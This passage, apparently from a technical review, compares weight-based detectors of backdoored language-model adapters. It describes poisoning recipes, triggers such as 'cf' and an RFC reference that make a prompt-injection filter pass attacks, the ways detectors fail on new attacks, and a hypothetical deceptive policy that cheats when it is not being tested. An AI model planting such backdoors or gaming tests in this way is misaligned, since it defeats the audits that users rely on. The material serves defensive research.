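The GPT-2-type model followed the same course, with traps appearing as accuracy on new questions began to fall. In the digit network, weight decay reduced the number of traps (to two in the first layer) and the loss of accuracy. Overall growth of the weights cannot explain the traps, because multiplying a matrix by a constant moves its eigenvalues and the fitted edge by the same factor. The tail exponent α was less consistent. In the earlier version, the digit network's average α fell from 2.9 to 1.1 as generalisation collapsed, but in modular addition α rose during the collapse.

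The networks were small, the settings were chosen to produce grokking, and Prakash and Martin started the digit network with weights eight times their usual size. In these experiments, the traps distinguished two kinds of failure that look alike unless the weights are examined. The traps do not detect memorisation in general, because there were none while the networks had memorised their training data but learned little else.

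A trap isn't necessarily a fault either. Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors and called a trap harmful if test accuracy then rose or fell. Replacing a trap usually lowered accuracy further or made little difference, so "harmful" mostly means that the network relies on the trap. To identify harmful traps without test data, they fed the network random inputs and measured how much its outputs changed when they replaced the trap.

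The trap count alone could not show what a trap did, so Prakash and Martin fed images to the collapsed digit network and altered its weights. The network answered "5" to almost any random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as its training images. Replacing one trap direction in its first layer weakened the general bias towards 5. They conclude that the network had come to depend on the overall magnitude of the input rather than the shape of the digit.

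There is much less evidence from large language models. Prakash and Martin found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI, but did not test whether the traps affected the models' behaviour. A few unusually large weights, which are common in language models, could produce traps without any overfitting. Prakash and Martin warn against using trap counts as safety scores without further tests, but also suggest that regulators could use the counts to gauge model safety.

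A trap count depends even less than a spectrum on what a network has learned to do. Aside from random variation due to the shuffle, it depends only on the matrix's shape and the values of its entries, regardless of their positions. Swapping the "allow" and "block" outputs of the moderation model described earlier would therefore leave its expected trap count unchanged.

### Badly learned and badly aimed

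An overfitted network has learned a rule poorly, but a deceptive network may have learned its rule well. For example, it could learn "follow the rules if this looks like a test, and otherwise cheat" and apply it correctly to tests and tasks it has never seen.

Suppose somebody swaps the labels 3 and 8 throughout the digit classifier's training set, so that about a fifth of all labels are wrong. The network can learn the swapped labels as easily as the true ones, and by the symmetry argument given earlier, its spectrum will follow the same distribution as if it had been trained on the true labels. If a fifth of the labels were instead wrong at random, α would rise. In Loftus's experiments, α therefore tracks how far the labels follow a learnable pattern, whether or not that pattern is the intended one.

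One of Loftus's own tests supports the same conclusion. It applied a noise detector calibrated on random errors to CIFAR-10 photographs that people had relabelled by hand. When about 9 per cent of the labels were wrong, the detector's estimate was off by 3 percentage points, but when about 40 per cent were wrong, it was 9 points too low. Loftus attributes the shortfall to the pattern in human mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs, which makes the labels appear cleaner than they are.

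Trap counts have a similar limitation. A well-learned deceptive policy will score highly on new examples from the same source as its training data, so it would resemble the networks that had just grokked, which had no traps.

A spectrum might still reveal a hidden behaviour that the network stored as a set of memorised exceptions. If a model had learned a particular harmful answer to each of several thousand unrelated prompts, it would have no common pattern to exploit and might need a separate direction for many of them, as Loftus's networks seem to have needed for random labels. A planted backdoor may or may not be stored this way, since one trigger shared by many examples is a simple rule. The exceptions would also have to be numerous. Loftus's predictions of test accuracy at new noise levels were off by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points on average, so exceptions that made up 1 per cent of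 the training data would probably be too few to detect, even if the auditor knew the training recipe.

Misalignment and overfitting could also have a common cause. Training for many passes over a small, harmful dataset may make a model both misaligned and overfitted, and traps would then be more common among misaligned models. But the same number of passes over an equally small, harmless dataset could overfit the model just as badly, and using that model as a matched control would remove the correlation between traps and misalignment.

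## Detecting backdoored adapters: two studies that disagree on the signal

Backdoored adapters are the main test bed for weight-based detectors, because the researcher plants the bad behaviour and so knows exactly what it is. Its strength is also easy to measure by the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted response. Adapters also take little compute to train, so one group can make hundreds. PADBench, the largest library of backdoored adapters, has 13,300, according to *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026).

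*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) already classified whole networks as clean or backdoored by their weights. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) Two studies from 2026 report perfect scores on the same task for adapters, also using only the weights, but they disagree on which signal works. One detects backdoored adapters by the shape of the spectrum and finds that the size of the weight change hardly helps. The other relies on size and gets little help from most measures of shape.

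### Five statistics for each attention matrix

In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The clean adapters learned from ordinary datasets of instructions, school mathematics, code and question answering. The poisoned ones also learned a backdoor, such as replying "HACKED" to any prompt containing the rare token "cf". Half of the triggers were rare tokens and half were particular phrases or patterns. Poisoned examples made up 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the training data.

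The detector examines the query, key, value and output attention matrices of layer 21. For each matrix, it takes the adapter's weight change ΔW = BA, with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and computes five statistics. The last two columns of the table show them for two invented rank-4 weight changes of the same overall size. One has singular values 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has four singular values of 2.18.

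| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 | Four equal singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | s₁ | 4 | 2.18 |
| Frobenius norm | √(s₁² + s₂² + …) | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Energy concentration | s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + …) | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| Kurtosis | mean of (w − w̄)⁴ / [mean of (w − w̄)²]², over the entries w of ΔW | about 7.3 | about 4.5 |

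The first two statistics measure size, although the leading singular value also depends on shape. Energy concentration and entropy measure only shape. Unlike the others, kurtosis depends on the individual entries, and so on the singular vectors as well as the singular values. If the singular vectors of a large matrix look random, its kurtosis is roughly 3 + 6Σsᵢ⁴/(Σsᵢ²)², the formula used to calculate the figures in the table. Kurtosis therefore rises when one direction dominates. It can also rise because the singular vectors put most of their weight on a few coordinates, which can't be detected from the singular values.

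Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues standardise each number, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and combine the results z by logistic regression:

P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training fits the 20 coefficients in w and the constant b to a set of labelled adapters. For each model family, that set had 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, and the test set had another 50 of each. The detector classified every test adapter correctly in all three families. An earlier version, which added the four matrices together before computing the statistics, got 97 of 100 right on Llama.

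Used individually, the measures of size were the weakest, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65, and energy concentration and kurtosis were the strongest. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoor is simple: a rule that links one trigger to one response needs few directions, so it should produce a dominant singular value, whereas ordinary tasks need many directions. The best single statistic and the most useful matrices differed between model families. The detector relied most on the value matrix in Qwen, on the query and value matrices in Gemma, and on the query, output and key matrices in Llama. In a separate comparison of 2,104 adapters, model family affected the statistics more than poisoning did, so each family needs its own calibration.

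The detector scored perfectly on 100 adapters, but only 50 of them were clean, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. If one adapter in a thousand were poisoned, that rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each real backdoor.

The study also does not report attack success rates, so some of the poisoned adapters may not have had working backdoors. It does not state which clean data the poisoned adapters were trained on, either. If the mix of tasks differed between the poisoned and benign adapters, the classifier could have learned to recognise the tasks instead of the backdoors.

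A worked example in the earlier version also gives inconsistent figures for a poisoned adapter: a leading singular value of 8.5, an energy concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. The first two figures imply that the singular values add up to 9.2, and a Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum. The later results may be unaffected, but they need independent replication. When Pitzalis and colleagues retested the earlier design on other attacks, it did no better than chance.

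### Update sizes in a prompt filter

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied one task in more depth. The adapters turn a language model into a security filter that labels each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. (A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions.) The trigger is the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. To poison an adapter, Lelle copied some of the injection prompts in the training set, put the trigger in front of each copy and labelled the copies BENIGN.

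Adding just 25 poisoned examples to the filter's 546 ordinary training examples raised the attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 2 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 96 per cent, so a user who tested the filter only on such prompts would not notice the backdoor.

These adapters change seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, or 196 in all. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of ΔW by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The most successful statistic was the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, which is high when some matrices change much more than others. Lelle calculated it and 18 other statistics for 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, each trained on data that included 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle later repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

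| Statistic | AUROC, 1.5B model (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | AUROC, 7B model (4 clean, 19 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average update size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| Average update size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| Spectral entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 |
| Spectral entropy, all matrices | 0.808 | 0.658 |
| Measures of spectral concentration | 0.52 to 0.64 | not given |

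On the smaller model, the measures of size did best, and most measures of concentration performed close to chance. Lelle concludes that the data decisively reject the idea that a backdoor is a dominant singular direction. That is too strong, because the poisoned adapter had the lower entropy in its MLP matrices in 110 of the 120 possible pairs. The spectra of those matrices were therefore somewhat more concentrated after poisoning, even if no single direction dominated.

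The perfect separation was also narrow. The spread ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the poisoned ones. Lelle describes the gap as about ten times the variation among the clean adapters, but by these figures it is about a third of that variation. The separation is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random ordering of 34 adapters would put the 4 clean ones lowest only once in 46,376 tries. The evidence for a low false-alarm rate is weaker, because Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean values. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding that threshold and setting off a false alarm.

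### The collapse on the larger model

On the 7B model, the spread of update sizes no longer separated the two groups. It ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 (now in units of 10⁻⁵) for the clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 for the poisoned ones. Weak backdoors cannot explain this overlap. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Adapters trained with just 15 had an average attack success rate of 96 per cent, but their average spread was 6.13, the same as for the clean adapters.

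The spread depended mainly on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All the adapters with seed 1, clean or poisoned, had a spread between 5.73 and 6.00. Those with seed 2 lay between 6.14 and 6.38, and those with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning raised the average spread by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of it on the 7B model. On the larger model, the effect of poisoning was roughly nine times smaller and the variation among clean adapters was almost twice as large.

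Lelle attributes this variation to the random starting weights, but the same seed also set the order of the training examples, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Even the AUROC of 0.645 may be inflated. Seed 42, which gave the highest values, accounts for nine of the 19 poisoned adapters but only one of the four clean ones. That imbalance would raise the AUROC even if poisoning had no effect.

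Other researchers have linked the failure of weight statistics to model size. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports that a signature known from image classifiers did not appear in code models, possibly because larger models spread the change over more weights. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the American research programme TrojAI also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades on large, complex ones. Size does not always prevent detection, though, since Pitzalis and colleagues separated poisoned from clean adapters almost perfectly on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when their classifier was trained on adapters of the same kinds. Lelle's result shows that one simple statistic can stop working on a larger model, but it comes from a single 7B model, so the cause could be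 particular to that model.

The statistic is sensitive to smaller changes too. On Llama 3.2 1B its AUROC was 0.556, but the average update size separated three clean from three poisoned adapters perfectly. The perfect separation is weak evidence, because a random ordering would produce it one time in twenty and Lelle tried many statistics. On Qwen 1.5B, changing the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 or 32 preserved the separation but shifted all the values. With the threshold from rank 16, the detector would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32.

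### A behavioural test that kept working

Lelle also tested the adapters by running them, putting each of about 20 phrases in front of known injection prompts and recording how often the filter then output BENIGN. The main score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate across all phrases. A clean filter should score near zero, and a backdoored one should score high if any of the phrases sets off the backdoor.

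On the 1.5B model, the score correctly separated poisoned from clean adapters in all 34 cases, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because other RFC references also set off the backdoor. With every RFC reference removed, the AUROC fell to 0.91 and the test missed five of the 30 poisoned adapters, all with relatively weak backdoors. On the 7B model, the old threshold of 0.025 still worked. The six poisoned adapters scored between 0.38 and 0.85, far above it, and the clean one scored 0.016. But one clean adapter is too few to estimate how often the test would raise false alarms. In a later experiment with a longer list of phrases, a clean 1.5B adapter scored 0.031, above the threshold.

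The test also depends on guessing something close to the trigger. When Lelle switched to the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and left related phrases off the list, three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 and a clean one scored 0.029. A weight statistic doesn't require such a guess, so a reliable one would be a valuable complement.

### Where the weights grew and where the backdoor acted

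The matrices that change most under poisoning do not necessarily carry out the backdoor. Lelle tested this connection on the 1.5B model. In each MLP, the gate and up matrices both take the input, and the down matrix turns their combined result into the output. Poisoning increased the average update size by 2.9 per cent in the gate matrices, 2.6 per cent in the up matrices and 1.9 per cent in the down matrices, compared with 0.4 to 1.4 per cent in the attention matrices. An earlier version of the study therefore proposed that the gate matrices carried out the backdoor.

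The test used activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal activity with the corresponding activity from another:

1. Run a clean adapter on 30 injection prompts that contain the trigger, and save the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers.
2. Run a poisoned adapter on the same prompts, substituting the saved outputs for its own.
3. Count how often it still answers BENIGN.
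4. Repeat for each of the 25 possible groups of four neighbouring layers.

Without patching, the attack succeeded on 73 per cent of these prompts.

| Type of matrix | Growth under poisoning | Lowest attack success after patching | Groups of layers that brought it below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (MLP) | 2.9% | 10% | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 1.9% | 3% | 13 of 25 |
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 47% | 0 of 25 |

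The gate matrices had grown more than the down matrices, but patching the down matrices did more to disable the backdoor. Patching had the strongest effects in the middle and later layers. Lelle withdrew the claim about the gate and now says only that the MLPs in those layers carry the backdoor.

The ranking of the two matrices may partly reflect their position. The down matrix produces the output of the whole MLP, so replacing it also removes whatever the gate and up matrices contributed. Patching it would probably have the larger effect even if the poison had changed only the gate. Lelle did not patch the up matrices, and used only one clean and one poisoned adapter. Still, the experiment supports the warning that the size of a weight change does not show how much it affects behaviour. Khilar found a starker case in small, fully fine-tuned language models. A weight statistic correctly identified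 words from the trigger, but the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time after Khilar restored every weight the statistic had examined to its original value.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the signal.

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Instructions, mathematics, code, question answering | Labelling prompts INJECTION or BENIGN |
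| Planted response | A fixed piece of text | The wrong one of two labels |
| Weights examined | Attention matrices in one layer | Attention and MLP matrices in all layers |
| Clean adapters for calibration | 400 per model family | 4 |
| Strongest statistics | Energy concentration and kurtosis | Spread and average of update sizes |
| Weak statistics | Size (0.57 to 0.65) | Concentration (0.52 to 0.64) |

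The choice of clean adapters probably explains much of the disagreement about size. All of Lelle's clean adapters learned the same task from the same data for 200 steps, so on the 1.5B model their values differed by less than 3 per cent and a small increase was visible. Adapters trained on eight different datasets will differ in size for many harmless reasons, and those differences would hide an increase of a few per cent. Paul's finding that size depends on the amount of training supports this explanation. If it is right, Lelle's statistic would also have done badly on the other study's adapters.

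The studies may disagree about concentration because their tasks differ. A filter that chooses between two labels might need only a few directions even when it is clean. Its backdoor can reuse the existing direction from INJECTION to BENIGN, so poisoning may add little concentration. A model that answers questions and writes code doesn't learn to reply "HACKED" from its ordinary task, so a backdoor that teaches it to do so is more likely to add a new dominant direction. Neither study tested this explanation, but planting both kinds of backdoor in both kinds of adapter would be an easy way to do so.

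Lelle could also have missed some concentration by averaging across matrices. If a backdoor concentrates the spectra of only a few matrices, an average over 196 will barely change. Entropy had a higher AUROC in the MLP matrices alone (0.917) than in all matrices (0.808), which is consistent with this explanation.

The studies also contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Lelle's list of statistics does not include kurtosis, one of the two strongest signals in the other study, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not examine the MLP matrices, where Lelle found the clearest signal. Both results could be correct for the adapters each study tested, in which case neither signal is a general sign of a backdoor.

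### Malice or an unusual training mixture

A poisoned adapter differs from a clean one in two ways. It has learned a harmful response, and its training data contained an unusual subset, with a strange phrase and answers that do not fit the rest. A detector could be responding to either. Lelle's 1.5B results include some adapters that separate the two, because their training data contained too few poisoned examples for the backdoor to work:

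| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Spread of update sizes (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.024 to 1.052 (four adapters) |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% | 1.079 (average of four) |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |

The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples behaved like clean ones, but their spreads all exceeded the clean maximum, so a detector using this statistic would flag them. The adapter with 10, which had no working backdoor, had a slightly higher spread than the one with 25. Each level has only one adapter, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that the statistic responds to unusual examples in the training data, whether or not the model has learned the backdoor. A flag might be useful to an auditor as a warning of attempted poisoning, but it would not be evidence of what the adapter does.

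Harmless differences in training can also trigger a detector. In Khilar's experiments, one version of a weight-based detector flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a different recipe from the reference models. Rescaling each weight change to a standard size removed both false alarms.

The missing control is a benign trigger, a phrase that the adapter learns to link to a harmless response through the same training recipe as the backdoor. A study could directly compare four versions of Lelle's filter, adding the same 25 injection prompts to the training data in a different form for each.

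| Version | Form of the 25 added examples |
|---|---|
| Extra data | The prompt with its correct label |
| Phrase only | The trigger phrase, then the prompt, with the correct label |
| Benign rule | The trigger phrase, then the prompt, with the correct label followed by a fixed reference number |
| Backdoor | The trigger phrase, then the prompt, with the label BENIGN |

The researcher would train every version with the same set of seeds and compare adapters that share a seed, since changing the seed alone can shift the statistic by more than the effect being measured. If the statistic rises as much for the benign rule as for the backdoor, it detects triggered rules in general, not malice. If adding the phrase alone raises it, it detects unusual text. A rise only for the backdoor would be more interesting, but it could still occur because the poisoned labels contradict the original ones.

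The control for the other study is even simpler. It would use the same triggers and poisoning rates, but the planted response would be "RECEIVED" instead of "HACKED". Both rules attach a fixed word to a trigger, and there is no obvious reason for one to need a more concentrated weight change than the other, so the detector would probably flag both.

In some cases, no weight statistic could tell a backdoor from a requested feature. Suppose a company asks for a filter that lets through messages from its own security testers, who start each message with an agreed phrase. The developer could train that filter on the same data Lelle used for the backdoor and, with the same seed, get identical weights. The filter would be backdoored only if the customer did not know about the phrase.

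No published study appears to have run the benign-trigger control. Khilar comes closest, using decoys that share some of the trigger's wording but leave the model's honest behaviour unchanged. Khilar counts it as a failure if the detector identifies a decoy instead of the trigger. In the main test, the detector identified a word from the true trigger in all 14 backdoored models. These decoys match the phrase-only version in the table, but each model that contains one also contains a real backdoor. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can find the right phrase in a backdoored model, but does not test whether it would classify a model as benign if the model's only trigger were harmless.

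## Whether backdoor detectors work on unfamiliar attacks and training methods

Lelle and Puertolas Merenciano et al. mostly tested their detectors on adapters made the same way as those used for calibration. An auditor of a public repository can seldom calibrate on adapters that match an attacker's, because the attacker chooses the trigger, training data and training method and discloses none of them. Training a detector on some attacks and testing it on others is more realistic, but it requires a large and varied collection of adapters.

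### The adapters in PADBench

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built such a collection. The 13,300 adapters in PADBench cover several base models, ranks from 8 to 2,048, and five training methods: LoRA and four variants of it called QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and AdaLoRA. In every backdoored adapter, 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. The main attacks differ in what sets off the backdoor:

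| Attack | Trigger | Planted response |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare token such as "cf" or "tq" | A fixed wrong label |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence about watching a 3D film | A fixed wrong label |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure | A fixed wrong label |
| StyleBkd | Text in the style of the Bible | A fixed wrong label |
| Alpaca | One invented word | Toxic text |
| Hard | A sentence that mentions Manchester United | Toxic text |

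Sun and colleagues used the first four attacks on models that sort news stories by topic (the AG News dataset) or film reviews by sentiment. A backdoored news classifier, for instance, gives the label "World" to any story that contains the trigger.

To make each adapter, Sun and colleagues drew a random sample from a dataset, poisoned it or left it clean, and fine-tuned a model on it. The clean and backdoored adapters in a group therefore learned the same ordinary task, whereas it is uncertain whether they did in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' study. But PADBench contains no adapters with harmless triggers, so it also lacks a benign-trigger control. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept adapters whose backdoors seldom worked. Their detector still classified the whole Hard test group correctly, which suggests that it can detect poisoned training even when the resulting backdoor is weak.

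### Raw weights and statistics for each attention head

Pitzalis and colleagues used PADBench to compare three detectors, which keep very different amounts of information about an adapter for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | Input to the classifier | Numbers per adapter |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | Every entry of the query and value changes in all 32 layers | About 1.07 billion |
| Z-PEFT | Spectral statistics for each attention head in all 32 layers | 49,152 |
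| Whole-projection statistics | Five statistics of one summed matrix in layer 21 | 5 |

Sun and colleagues' detector, PEFTGuard, is a neural network that processes the raw weight changes as if they were a stack of images. Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, Z-PEFT, is a logistic regression. The third detector is the five-statistic one described earlier.

Z-PEFT computes statistics separately for each attention head. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each has its own rows in the query and value matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, with 128 rows each. Z-PEFT computes the singular values of the weight change in a head's rows and keeps the eight largest, together with eight summaries of size and shape, such as the stable rank and the entropy. It does this for the query change, the value change and the sum of the two, which gives 49,152 statistics in total (32 layers × 32 heads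 × 3 matrices × 16 statistics).

The singular values are cheap to compute because the changes have low rank. If B_h holds a head's rows of B, its block is B_h A. A standard factorisation gives B_h = Q_b R_b and Aᵀ = Q_a R_a, where the columns of Q_b and of Q_a are unit vectors at right angles. The block is then

B_h A = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ

and its non-zero singular values are those of the small matrix R_b R_aᵀ. For an adapter of rank 16, that matrix is 16 × 16, while the block is 128 × 4,096. The step works because singular values ignore rotations, the same property that makes a spectrum content-blind.

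Dividing the matrix into heads recovers some information that its overall spectrum lacks. Suppose a weight change has only one nonzero singular value, 4. If the change affects only one head, that head's leading singular value is 4 and every other head's is 0. If it affects all 32 heads equally, each head's leading singular value is 4/√32, or about 0.71. The spectrum of the whole matrix is the same in both cases.

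### Training on one attack and testing on another

The two larger detectors are almost perfect on familiar attacks. Z-PEFT's AUROC was at least 0.998 when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same AG News attack. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of at least 0.996 for PEFTGuard.

Performance fell when the detectors were tested on an attack they had not been trained on. The four AG News attacks give twelve ways to train on one and test on another. Mean AUROC across these was 0.872 for Z-PEFT, 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for the whole-projection statistics. Z-PEFT beat PEFTGuard in eight of the twelve. Z-PEFT's AUROC ranged from 0.601 for one pairing of RIPPLES and Syntactic to 0.996 for one pairing of Syntactic and StyleBkd, so its average is a poor predictor of its performance on any particular new attack.

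The whole-projection statistics did badly even on familiar attacks, so the 0.479 may not reflect a failure to transfer. When trained and tested on the same attack, they had an AUROC of 0.452 on RIPPLES, 0.413 on Syntactic and 0.640 on StyleBkd. Pitzalis and colleagues also appear to have retested the earlier version, which uses five statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had chosen layer 21 for a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, and PADBench has weight changes for only two of the four attention matrices they used. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against applying the early design unchanged to new adapters, but it provides little evidence about the later version, which uses 20 numbers.

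This also does not prove that Z-PEFT is better because it divides the matrices into heads. Z-PEFT also covers 32 layers instead of one, analyzes the query and value changes both separately and added together, and uses more statistics. The natural control would compute the same 16 statistics for each whole matrix in every layer. Pitzalis and colleagues do not report this control, and when they analyzed the trained classifier, they found no head or layer that consistently dominated its decisions.

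Besides ranking adapters well, a detector needs a suitable threshold, the score above which an adapter counts as suspicious. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on StyleBkd, its AUROC on the other three attacks was between 0.718 and 0.849, but its accuracy on all three was exactly 50 per cent, as happens when a classifier gives every adapter in a balanced test set the same label. The threshold therefore failed on the new attacks, even though the scores still partly separated backdoored adapters from benign ones.

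Pitzalis and colleagues avoid this problem by using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor wouldn't know. If there are n, they flag the n adapters with the highest scores. They say the resulting accuracies measure how well the scores separate the groups, not how the detector would perform in use.

### More attacks in the training set

Training on several attacks should help a detector learn what they have in common. Pitzalis and colleagues tested this by training on three AG News attacks and holding out the fourth. Sun and colleagues had run a similar experiment with a modified PEFTGuard, using a training objective that groups adapters of the same class together and averaging the weights of three trained classifiers. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out attack:

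| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, as retested by Pitzalis and colleagues | Modified PEFTGuard, as reported by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 |

Z-PEFT clearly beat the retested PEFTGuard in large part because PEFTGuard's computing time was limited. The raw weights for 850 training adapters would have filled about 3.3 terabytes of memory, so Pitzalis and colleagues had to load them repeatedly from disk, and they stopped training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues' modified version of PEFTGuard matched or beat Z-PEFT on three of the four attacks. The results come from separate studies, so small differences mean little, but nothing in them suggests that spectral statistics transfer better than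 raw weights when computing time is plentiful. Z-PEFT's advantage is that it takes less computing time, about 31 minutes for the whole procedure.

In a harder test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, training methods and ranks. It still did well on most held-out attacks, with AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.998 on the four from AG News. But its AUROC on the held-out Alpaca attack was only 0.635, compared with 1.000 when the training set included other Alpaca adapters.

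Z-PEFT failed on Alpaca even though its training set included the Hard attack, which also makes a model produce toxic text. If Z-PEFT had learned a general sign of that harmful response, it should have detected Alpaca too. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that the two attacks were too different in style. Whatever the reason, the detector seems to have relied on features of the attack other than the harm it was meant to cause.

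### A ranking that reversed

The worst results came when detectors were tested on AdaLoRA, a training method absent from their training data. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on adapters made by four of five methods and tested it on adapters made by the fifth. The AUROC was at least 0.992 when the fifth method was LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ or DoRA, but 0.263 when it was AdaLoRA. PEFTGuard, trained only on LoRA adapters, transferred well to QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA but had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, meaning that it gave practically every clean adapter a higher score than every backdoored one.

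The detectors did find a difference between clean and backdoored adapters, since reversing PEFTGuard's ranking would have separated the two groups perfectly. AdaLoRA cannot have simply raised every adapter's score by the same amount, because that would have made the threshold wrong but left the ranking unchanged. For the ranking to reverse, the difference between clean and backdoored adapters, as the detector measures it, must change direction.

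Both groups of researchers suspect that AdaLoRA's way of allocating rank is the cause, but neither tested this. AdaLoRA writes the weight change in a form like a singular value decomposition and adjusts each matrix's rank during training based on how important that matrix seems. A difference in rank alone is probably not the cause, because Z-PEFT's AUROC stayed at 0.96 or above when Pitzalis and colleagues held out any single rank.

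An invented example shows how a reversal could happen. Suppose a backdoor lowers the stable rank from 5 to 3 under LoRA but raises it from 2 to 4 under AdaLoRA. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters learns to associate a low stable rank with a backdoor, so it will rate the clean AdaLoRA adapters, at 2, as more likely to be backdoored than the ones that actually are, at 4.

A statistic's likelihood ratio can be above 1 for one training recipe and below 1 for another. Z-PEFT's accuracy on AdaLoRA was 28.8 per cent. If half the test adapters were backdoored, Pitzalis and colleagues' threshold flagged 28.8 per cent of the backdoored adapters and 71.2 per cent of the clean ones. A flag would then multiply the odds of a backdoor by about 0.4, so it would be evidence that the adapter was clean.

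A statistic that changes its meaning in this way shows at most how one training method responds to poisoned data, so an auditor has to know the method before interpreting it. An auditor can recognise AdaLoRA adapters by their extra set of scaling values, and both detectors separated clean AdaLoRA adapters from backdoored ones perfectly when their training sets included AdaLoRA examples. But an auditor can't prepare in this way for a method that nobody has yet put in a training set, and the adapter file does not record which attack to expect.

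PADBench has weight changes only for the query and value matrices, so nobody knows whether Z-PEFT would work on adapters that change the MLPs, where Lelle found the clearest signal. Pitzalis and colleagues also did not test an adversary who knows about the detector and could try to make an adapter's statistics look normal.

### Evidence from the TrojAI programme

The broadest evidence on weight-based detection comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. From 2020, teams built detectors and submitted them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested them on models the teams could not see. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) confirm in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis is fast but degrades on large, complex models, and that it works best when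 labelled examples are available. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, which requires running the model many times.

One team, which included Michael Mahoney of the heavy-tailed theory, trained classifiers on weight statistics such as norms, stable ranks and singular values. Another team's linear classifier used the weights themselves, after subtracting those of a reference model. Four rounds of the competition have AUROCs for both:

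| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are good overall, but a method that did well in one round sometimes did much worse in another, even on the same type of task. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in an earlier round of object detection and close to chance in round 13. The weight statistics scored 0.99 in two rounds of malware detection and 0.72 in the third.

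In a separate comparison with the same dataset and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues give the same explanation as the study of code models, that a large network can spread a backdoor over more weights. But they warn that the models differed in more than size. Larger models have more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

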